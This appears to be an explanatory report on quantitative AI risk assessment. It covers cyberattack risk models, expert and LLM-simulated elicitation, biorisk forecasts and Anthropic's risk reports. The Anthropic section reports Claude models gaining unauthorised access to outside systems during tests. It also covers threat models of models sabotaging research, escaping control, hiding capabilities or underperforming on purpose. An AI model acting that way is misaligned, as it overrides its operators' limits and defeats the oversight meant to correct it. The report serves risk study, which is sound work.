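| leading cyber-capable institution | sabotage of a major electricity distributor | higher |
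| top cyber unit of a leading state | espionage against a weapons manufacturer | lower |

Two benchmarks serve as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither covers social engineering (manipulating people), which the phishing scenarios depend on.

Turning a benchmark result into a single level of ability is awkward. In the best BountyBench result the team knew of, an AI solved five tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the AI as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. Yet three of the five tasks it had solved were much harder than that. If one of those three requires a skill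 that an attacker lacks, the risk model doesn't account for the AI's ability to provide it.

### A ransomware attack worked through

The fifth scenario illustrates the formula. A group of about ten criminals exploits a flaw in a small company's public web application, copies and encrypts its data, and demands money. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 such groups exist and that they seek an average ransom of roughly $100,000. The middle column below lists their baseline probabilities. The last column changes two of them, because some of the human experts thought that an AI able to solve the harder benchmark tasks could raise both to nearly 100%. The other probabilities are held constant, so the last column is a partial illustration and not the team's own result.

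| Stage | Without AI | With a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| get in through the web application | 60% | almost 100% |
| run malicious code | 50% | 50% |
| gain wider access rights | 70% | 70% |
| spread through the network | 65% | 65% |
| encrypt the data | 80% | almost 100% |
| get the victim to pay | 30% | 30% |
| **All stages** | **3.3%** | **6.8%** |

Any stage that almost always succeeds would lower both totals slightly, and the team did not re-estimate such stages for AI. To get an annual figure, suppose that each group makes ten attempts a year, which is an invented number:

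- without AI: 200 × 10 × 0.0328 × $100,000 ≈ $6.6 million
- with AI: 200 × 10 × 0.0683 × $100,000 ≈ $13.7 million

These figures cover only ransoms. In the baseline, about 11% of attempts reach encryption, which results in about 218 victims a year, of whom 66 pay. The other 152 still have to rebuild their systems, so the team estimates recovery costs as a separate factor.

A higher success probability could raise the total at most ninefold, because even if AI made every technical stage certain, the chance of payment would still be 30%. The numbers of groups and attempts have no such limit. If AI doubled both, the total would rise from $13.7 million to about $55 million.

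The experts disagreed considerably about these two factors. Some argued that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is not technical, citing the criminal service LockBit, which asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code. On the number of attempts, some noted that AI can greatly shorten the search for flaws, which takes up much of a group's time. Others doubted that groups would want to attack much more often, since this could attract attention.

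### Distributions and simulation

Single figures like these hide the uncertainty, so Murray and colleagues collect a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then fits a curve to each set of answers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as attempts it uses a PERT distribution, whose average depends on the lower limit a, the most likely value m and the upper limit b:

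average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

In each round of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's curves. This preserves an expert's tendency to be pessimistic about several factors at once, which averaging across experts would hide.

The PERT formula also helps to explain the two results in the table of attacks where AI seems to reduce the risk. Suppose the baseline for attempts is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 45. The average is (5 + 40 + 45) / 6 = 15. If the estimate with AI has the same best guess but a range of 8 to 14, the average drops to 10.3, and the estimated risk falls by almost a third. Murray and colleagues found that the language models standing in for experts did narrow the ranges in this way. They give a second reason for the lower results, which is that the models' estimates also reflected the possibility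 that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Because the effect of the narrower ranges is an artefact, the two "lower" entries are hard to take seriously.

### Results and omissions

The risk models' estimates rose further when the team assumed an AI that could solve even the hardest of the selected tasks. This second setting is probably the better guide to current AI models, because the October 2025 setting is now more than a year old.

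The factor that contributes most to the increase, out of the four, varies by scenario but is never the number of attempts. Among the tactics, AI helps most with gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The team also compared pairs of scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for electricity distributors.

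The uncertainty is large and generally grows with the assumed ability of the AI. All four factors contribute about equally to it, so no single measurement would remove most of it. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, the small-company ransomware scenario, and simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In the ransomware scenario, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

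For a developer, the models' biggest omission is safeguards. All nine assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get around most protections. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains this access. A signatory of the Code would need this factor to compare risk with and without safeguards in its Model Report. Estimating it would also mean considering whether one disguise could defeat several safeguards, a possibility the nine models don't include.

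### Two other approaches

Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attacker. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor considers four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and access permit, and which parts of society it could affect. Both competence and incompetence count as sources of danger. For example, a system competent in medicine might help someone make a poison, and an incompetent one might recommend the wrong dose. The assessor then traces pathways forwards from the system, much as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm, much as in a fault tree.

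This framework multiplies three probabilities: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The assessor does not need precise values, only the right order-of-magnitude band for the product. Invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, give 0.0005, which falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A ten-level matrix combines the band with the severity. Because the bands have defined odds, "unlikely" means the same to every reader, which the Code does not ensure. Murray and colleagues warn that the wider search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

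*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines when a cyber risk becomes intolerable and finds that many developers' thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. One of the few numerical thresholds, set by the AI company Magic, is reached when a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Even this threshold measures only the attacker's costs, not the harm an attack would cause.

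They propose a Bayesian network that gives the probability that a threat has crossed a stated threshold, with phishing as the case study. The network has nodes for defences as well as attackers' abilities, so the probability can fall when companies improve their email filters. SaferAI's nine models, by comparison, do not include new defences against AI-assisted attacks. The main practical difficulty is the number of probabilities required. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024, and no data exist for most of them. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

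### Objections and replies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include the lead author from each of the three approaches. Much of the sharpest criticism of these models therefore comes from people who build them.

Engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk because they leave out so many scenarios. A lower bound is enough for comparing countermeasures, but in release decisions it can only show that a risk is too high, not that it is low enough.

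Multiplying a baseline rate also fails for new kinds of attack. If no amateurs attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by ten to account for AI still yields zero. Murray and colleagues reply that entirely new scenarios probably make up little of the total risk over the next 12 months. That looks optimistic given what happened in 2025. Jackson and colleagues describe how, early that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In November, Anthropic reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

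Most current models treat their parameters as independent, but any of the 45 pairs among ten parameters may be related. For example, an AI that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose AI is equally likely to triple each of two factors or leave it unchanged. If the factors are independent, the probability of a ninefold increase is 25% and the average increase is fourfold. If they always move together, the probability is 50% and the average is fivefold. Assuming independence therefore understates the worst outcomes most.

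SaferAI's models avoid part of this problem. Experts estimate each stage's probability assuming the previous stage succeeded, so the probabilities can validly be multiplied, and tying the stages to the same benchmarks captures some of what they share. But the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Murray and colleagues also identify a common cause that could affect every model at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI deliberately underperforms, all the estimates will be too low.

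These models are poorly validated, and better mathematics cannot fix that, because the catastrophes that matter most have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against uplift studies and running several models with different assumptions. Two models might disagree widely about annual damage but still rank countermeasures in the same order, and a policymaker could use that ranking. SaferAI's team wants to register predictions before uplift studies begin. One of its models already predicts that once AI solves all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice. A public prediction that could prove wrong is more useful than another round of expert review, though AI and cybercrime are changing so fast that it would be hard to prove what caused a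 rise.

Each of these models also describes a single moment, but attackers and defenders adapt. According to figures collected by Murray and colleagues, the average payout to LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. A change of that size would cut the ransom total in the worked scenario by five-sixths, even if AI did not change. Workshop participants generally wanted modellers to update their models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

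Proponents mainly reply that building a model is useful even before anyone trusts its numbers, a point the IEC committee also makes about quantitative techniques. The modeller has to write down assumptions, and can then see where evidence is missing and where an attack is most likely to fail. The ransomware scenario supports this. The step most likely to fail is payment, which has a 30% chance of happening. The estimators attributed this low figure mainly to the victim's backups, insurance and company policy. A government could promote offline backups on that basis whether the true figure is 20% or 40%. However, this argument does not help with release decisions, for which the size of the number matters.

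A developer could instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This arguably fits the available evidence better, because a finding such as "the model failed at this task despite serious attempts to make it succeed" supports an argument directly, but turning it into a probability requires a guess. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not aim to cover all the scenarios or to estimate likelihood, and that risk models should supply evidence for them. A safety case also becomes less certain with each uncertain claim it depends on. If it depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole case, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of every claim. A safety case is therefore strongest when it depends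 on few claims, for example when tests show convincingly that a model cannot help with a step that every attack requires.

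## Expert elicitation studies of AI risk

Quantified models of AI risk need numbers that nobody has measured, so modellers ask experts for estimates. How useful these estimates are depends heavily on how the modellers ask. Several studies since 2025 have followed a strict enough procedure for outsiders to check the results, and predictions from two of them were later tested against real outcomes. In one study, experts expected AI to reach a level of performance on a test years later than it did. In the other, experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

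### How structured elicitation differs from asking advisers

If a company asks three advisers whether disguises that defeat both of the chatbot's safeguards are common, each will interpret the question slightly differently. Structured elicitation starts by giving every expert the same precise question, such as "What percentage of the dangerous requests that the chatbot receives next month will use a disguise that gets past both safeguards?" Each expert answers alone and gives reasons, sees the other experts' answers and reasons, and then answers again. The organiser combines the second answers by a stated rule.

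A careful organiser also checks whether experts are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The organiser can test this with questions whose answers are already known.

Delphi studies are slow because they repeat anonymous rounds until the answers converge. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. They also cite a 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

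*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a modified Delphi method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts make private estimates, discuss the question to clear up its wording and share evidence, and then make private estimates again. They don't have to agree, because the organiser combines their answers mathematically. Open discussion protects less against a dominant colleague than standard Delphi does, but it helps reveal when experts have read the question differently.

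For its cyber models, SaferAI asked experts for ranges using the method from the IDEA protocol. Experts tend to make a range too narrow when they must give it at a fixed confidence, such as 90%, so under IDEA they can state their own confidence instead.

The method for combining experts' answers can affect the result as much as the answers themselves. One extreme answer can shift a mean, but a median doesn't depend on how extreme any answer is. Some organisers give more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. The AI studies below weight all experts equally in their main figures.

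### From hacking exercises to the probability of malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on one step of one attack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted deceptive emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would successfully develop and deploy the malware, assuming the emails had worked and the group had full access to an AI model. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

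The team invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI from think tanks, universities, research labs and governments. Eleven accepted and nine attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left after the first hour, and the team discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question, so five complete sets of estimates remained.

The experts worked in two panels, with people from the same organisation placed apart. They considered five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the AI could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The table gives the average revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers the team published. Seven experts contributed to the first two rows and five to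 the rest.

| Hardest exercise the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| exploit a memory flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| get past a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| break out of a Python sandbox | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
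| defeat a web application firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The team concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

The gap between the groups came from a disagreement about what the exercises show. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that each exercise isolates one problem, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI. (The groups never actually heard each other's arguments, because each discussed the exercises separately.)

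Discussion narrowed the spread of estimates within each group but not the gap between the groups. One member of Group B began at 75% for the easiest exercise and ended at 30%. A member of Group A went from 40% to 55% on the fourth exercise, close to the 60% that the other two had settled on. For the last exercise, Group A's estimates were 70%, 70% and 75%, while both members of Group B gave 38%. The mean of these five estimates is 58% and the median is 70%. If any one member of Group A had missed the session, the median would have dropped to 54%.

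The wording also left participants unsure how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the exercise once or every time. In its later methodology, the team defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate at each step because the exercises kept getting harder.

Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, doubts that asking experts directly for the total annual risk would be better than asking these narrow questions. Experts already interpret narrow questions differently, and with a broad one they might each have a different attack in mind without anybody noticing.

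The team concluded that building more exercises of this kind would not settle the disagreement. Uplift studies would help more because they leave less for the expert to infer.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's later study of ransomware showed how hard it is to scale this up. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI ability could require each expert to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, in each of two rounds. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

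The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts seem to have been consistently overconfident or underconfident.

For its other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, and sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when that AI can do everything the other can.

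Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure, including the facilitator, and repeated both SaferAI studies with two models whose training data ended before the studies came out. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. GPT-5.1's closeness to Group A is not clearly a success, because the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's answers were on average at least 11.6 points from Group B's.

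In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again followed the human medians on probabilities but departed from them on quantities. They also set the ransom far too low. Their written reasoning showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the amount by the 30% chance of payment, although the question concerned only victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Rerunning a human panel to fix one ambiguous sentence would have taken weeks.

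Agreement between simulated experts and people does not show that either is right, so the two researchers also had the simulated experts predict an AI agent's known score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by about 5 or 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. Most of this advantage depended on having the agents' names. The stated ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one test score from others is also much easier than predicting what a criminal gang will manage, so the result is little evidence of how well simulated experts can estimate the quantities that matter most in a risk model.

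In a simulated panel, different roles played by the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart in the first round and only 0.5 points apart after feedback. The same role played by different models gave answers 4.8 points apart, and feedback barely changed this. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, so anyone who uses such a panel should run it on several models and report the first-round spread. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants objected that the method had too little validation, but there was also strong interest in testing it because few people understand both AI and a particular danger.

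### AI and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the main source on biological risk. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that probability.

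| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| the same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The institute tested the safeguards in the influenza scenario, so the 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% rather than the 1.5%. Based on these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

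*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report that combines expert elicitation with historical cases, also estimates that AI could make an epidemic more likely. It considers only attacks by individuals. If AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to plan an attack and make a pathogen as complex as influenza, the report estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

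Most participants in the institute's study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did, so most of the panel had been wrong by at least five years. Signatories of the EU Code who use forecasts to estimate when a model will reach its next risk tier should probably allow for errors of this size.

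An expert who had answered "1.5% if AI passes this test" should have moved to roughly 1.5% when AI passed it early. But when the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels differ too much for this to be a contradiction, but the fivefold increase clearly did not appear in the second panel's estimate. One possible reason is that when people learn an AI has passed a test, they decide the test meant less than they had thought.

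### Forecasts scored against a laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence so far on how well experts predict the effects of AI, because it compares the forecasts of 77 people with the results of an experiment. In the experiment, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the AI models of summer 2025, some of them with biosecurity safeguards removed.

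| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecast for novices with AI was nearly eight times too high, possibly because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Superforecasters were the most accurate, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The difference between the two arms of the trial, about five people versus four, was not significant either. The trial rules out the large benefit that most forecasters expected from those models, but not a small one, and models have improved greatly since.

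Together, the o3 result and the trial suggest that experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much an AI that scores well on them would help a novice in the lab. Group B in the malware study had made a similar argument about hacking exercises.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the trial results and one another's answers. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The middle half of the original estimates spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%, which narrowed considerably in the second survey. Some of this narrowing may have come from seeing one another's answers rather than from the trial results. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success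 rate from 5% to 25%, and the median was 0.7%.

### Estimates that no outcome can score

Nobody will be able to check the epidemic figures in the same way. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 0.997 if the annual risk is 0.3% and 0.985 if it is 1.5%, so one such year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.01. It would take about 190 such years to favour it by ten to one. A release decision that depends on whether the risk is above or below 1% therefore relies on an estimate that nobody will have enough observations to correct in time.

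Comparisons between elicited figures are more reliable than the figures themselves. If every expert's figures were five times too high, the safeguards in the influenza scenario would still remove nine-tenths of the added risk, because the error affects the figures with and without safeguards equally. An error about the safeguards themselves would not cancel out. Elicitation also helps identify exactly what experts disagree about. A two-hour workshop in the malware study narrowed a vague dispute about AI and cybercrime to the testable question of whether success in isolated exercises predicts success at messy real-world work. Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of elicitation as partly a substitute for evaluations that measure the wrong things, and they want both to improve.

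The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), mixes estimates of both kinds. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered its questions in May and June. The median expert put the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Nobody can score those figures, since forecasters who are right about the worst case may not survive it. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out. Without such an exact definition, the forecasters would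 now disagree about whether the event had occurred.

The forecasts of cybercrime losses will be the easiest to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, and the median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual figure will show whether either forecast was close, though fraud can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

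## Anthropic's published risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a pilot risk report in October 2025 and two full reports in 2026. The company sets out pathways to catastrophe and argues, step by step, that its models are unlikely to complete them. The argument is structured much like an event tree, but Anthropic gives its conclusions in words such as "low", and several steps depend on the same assumption about what its models can conceal.

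### The policy, the system cards and the risk reports

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risk. In version 2.2 (May 2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) introduced risk reports and a roadmap of safety work. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 also abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

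Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, covering the model's abilities and safeguards and whether the model changes the company's view of the overall risk. A risk report covers all of Anthropic's models at once, including those it uses only internally, along with its monitoring and security. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains this division. It also mentions a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU Code, so a risk report need not match the Model Report that the AI Office receives. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it published a system card, and the August risk report remained its latest full assessment.

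Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the pilot report as practice for future obligations under the policy. They considered whether models already in use might take harmful actions on their own, and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic mostly used evidence from before 20 August 2025 and published the report on 28 October, almost ten weeks later. The gap for the August 2026 report was 30 days.

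### The misalignment argument in order

A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers an indirect harm in which a model with wide access inside an AI company or a government tampers with research, software or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to versions of this threat that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. The definition does not specify the starting chance. A 50% rise would add one percentage point to a chance of 2% and five to a chance of 10%.

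The February report has eight pathways. Four involve research, code and training data at an AI developer such as Anthropic. Two involve a model escaping the company's control or running unnoticed on its systems, and the last two involve sabotage at other AI developers or in governments.

Anthropic also compares two situations, in effect a short scenario analysis. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, the harm would be "very unlikely". If models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight, the harm would be "highly plausible", and its likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the report, fell between the two. Anthropic used it heavily, sometimes without a human operator, but considered it fully reliable only on simpler tasks.

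By August, the company had reorganised the argument into eight claims, which the table lists in the order they appear in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Pervasive misalignment would show in most of what a model does, while context-dependent misalignment would show only in some situations.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong ability to act covertly | models are unlikely to have it |
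| 2 | known misalignment | expected harm is low |
| 3 | unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | very unlikely |
| 4 | unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | expected harm is low |
| 5 | catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | likely to be mitigated |
| 6 | catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| 7 | threat modelling | sufficient |
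| 8 | misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | risk is low |

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 3 comes from its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, from the current models' training, and from its alignment assessment, which tests and audits how a model behaves. The safeguards behind Claims 5 and 6 include monitoring of internal use, closed environments for risky work, review of code changes and protection of the model's weights. The overall rating is "low".

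The pathways take up about ten pages of the February report but only about two of the August report, where the claims take up about forty. This makes the August argument more like a safety case than a risk model. A critic can challenge it claim by claim, but the argument puts less emphasis on following any one route from the first act of sabotage to the harm. Claim 7, that Anthropic has not missed an important threat, also gets only about two pages, although Jackson and colleagues consider this problem among the hardest in modelling general-purpose AI.

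### Branches, verbal likelihoods and a shared weakness

Anthropic does fairly well on the first two of the six questions for developers' assessments. It sets out pathways, though they end at a higher chance of catastrophe rather than at harm to people. Its argument also branches by type of misalignment, internal or external use, and whether the threat is reversible.

Claims 3 and 6 together resemble one branch of an event tree, in which the misalignment is present and the safeguards then either stop the harm or fail to. Anthropic partly accounts for how the safeguards' success depends on the type of misalignment. It considers them "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

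Invented numbers show what else the branch depends on. Suppose that experience with earlier models puts the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment at 10%. The alignment assessment misses 20% of models with this problem and passes every model without it. If a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

If the safeguards would fail to stop such a model 40% of the time, the chance that a model is misaligned and could get past them is 0.022 × 0.40, or about 0.9%.

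If the model is better at concealment than Anthropic believes, the assessment might miss 80% of misaligned models and the safeguards might fail 80% of the time. A model that passes would then have an 8.2% chance of being misaligned, and the chance of both misalignment and safeguard failure would be 0.082 × 0.80, or about 6.5%. This is more than seven times the earlier figure, because one mistaken assumption weakened both the evidence and the safeguards.

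Claim 1 is Anthropic's argument against this possibility, but the company also acknowledges the possibility. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and another is that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A sensitivity analysis of Claim 1 would be a sensible next step. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, but kept the rating at "low".

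Verbal ratings are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the analysis. Readers might have noticed the mistake sooner if the ratings had been 1% and 0.1%.

### Why the rating rose

In August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The same outside partner built all the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The models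 also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Because these cases had a common cause, an analyst who treated each test's isolation from the internet as an independent barrier would have underestimated the chance of several incidents.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which the company discovered while collecting material for METR. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so they might share a blind spot.

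Anthropic attributed the higher rating to its "increased uncertainty". A one-word rating cannot show whether the risk has grown or the company has become less certain about it. A probability range could show the difference, because greater uncertainty alone might widen the range without moving its midpoint.

It is also unclear what would follow from a rating higher than "low". In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. This decision rule sets no maximum acceptable risk, so an outsider cannot easily tell which finding would have led Anthropic to stop. The company also assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment is an important check, since the added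 risk can look small simply because competitors' models are dangerous too.

### The biological weapons assessment

Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, each with a capability threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

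The system card for Mythos 5.1 contains most of the evidence in the table. For the exercises with people, Anthropic mainly used a version of the model without its usual refusals, so that the results would show what the model could do.

| Exercise | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | specialists work through scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4 | biology median of 2; chemistry experts split |
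| Tabletop exercise | five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, have 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease | graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
| Two long virology tasks | automatic scoring, with results above 0.80 considered notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | experts' average of 0.221 considered notable | 0.58 |

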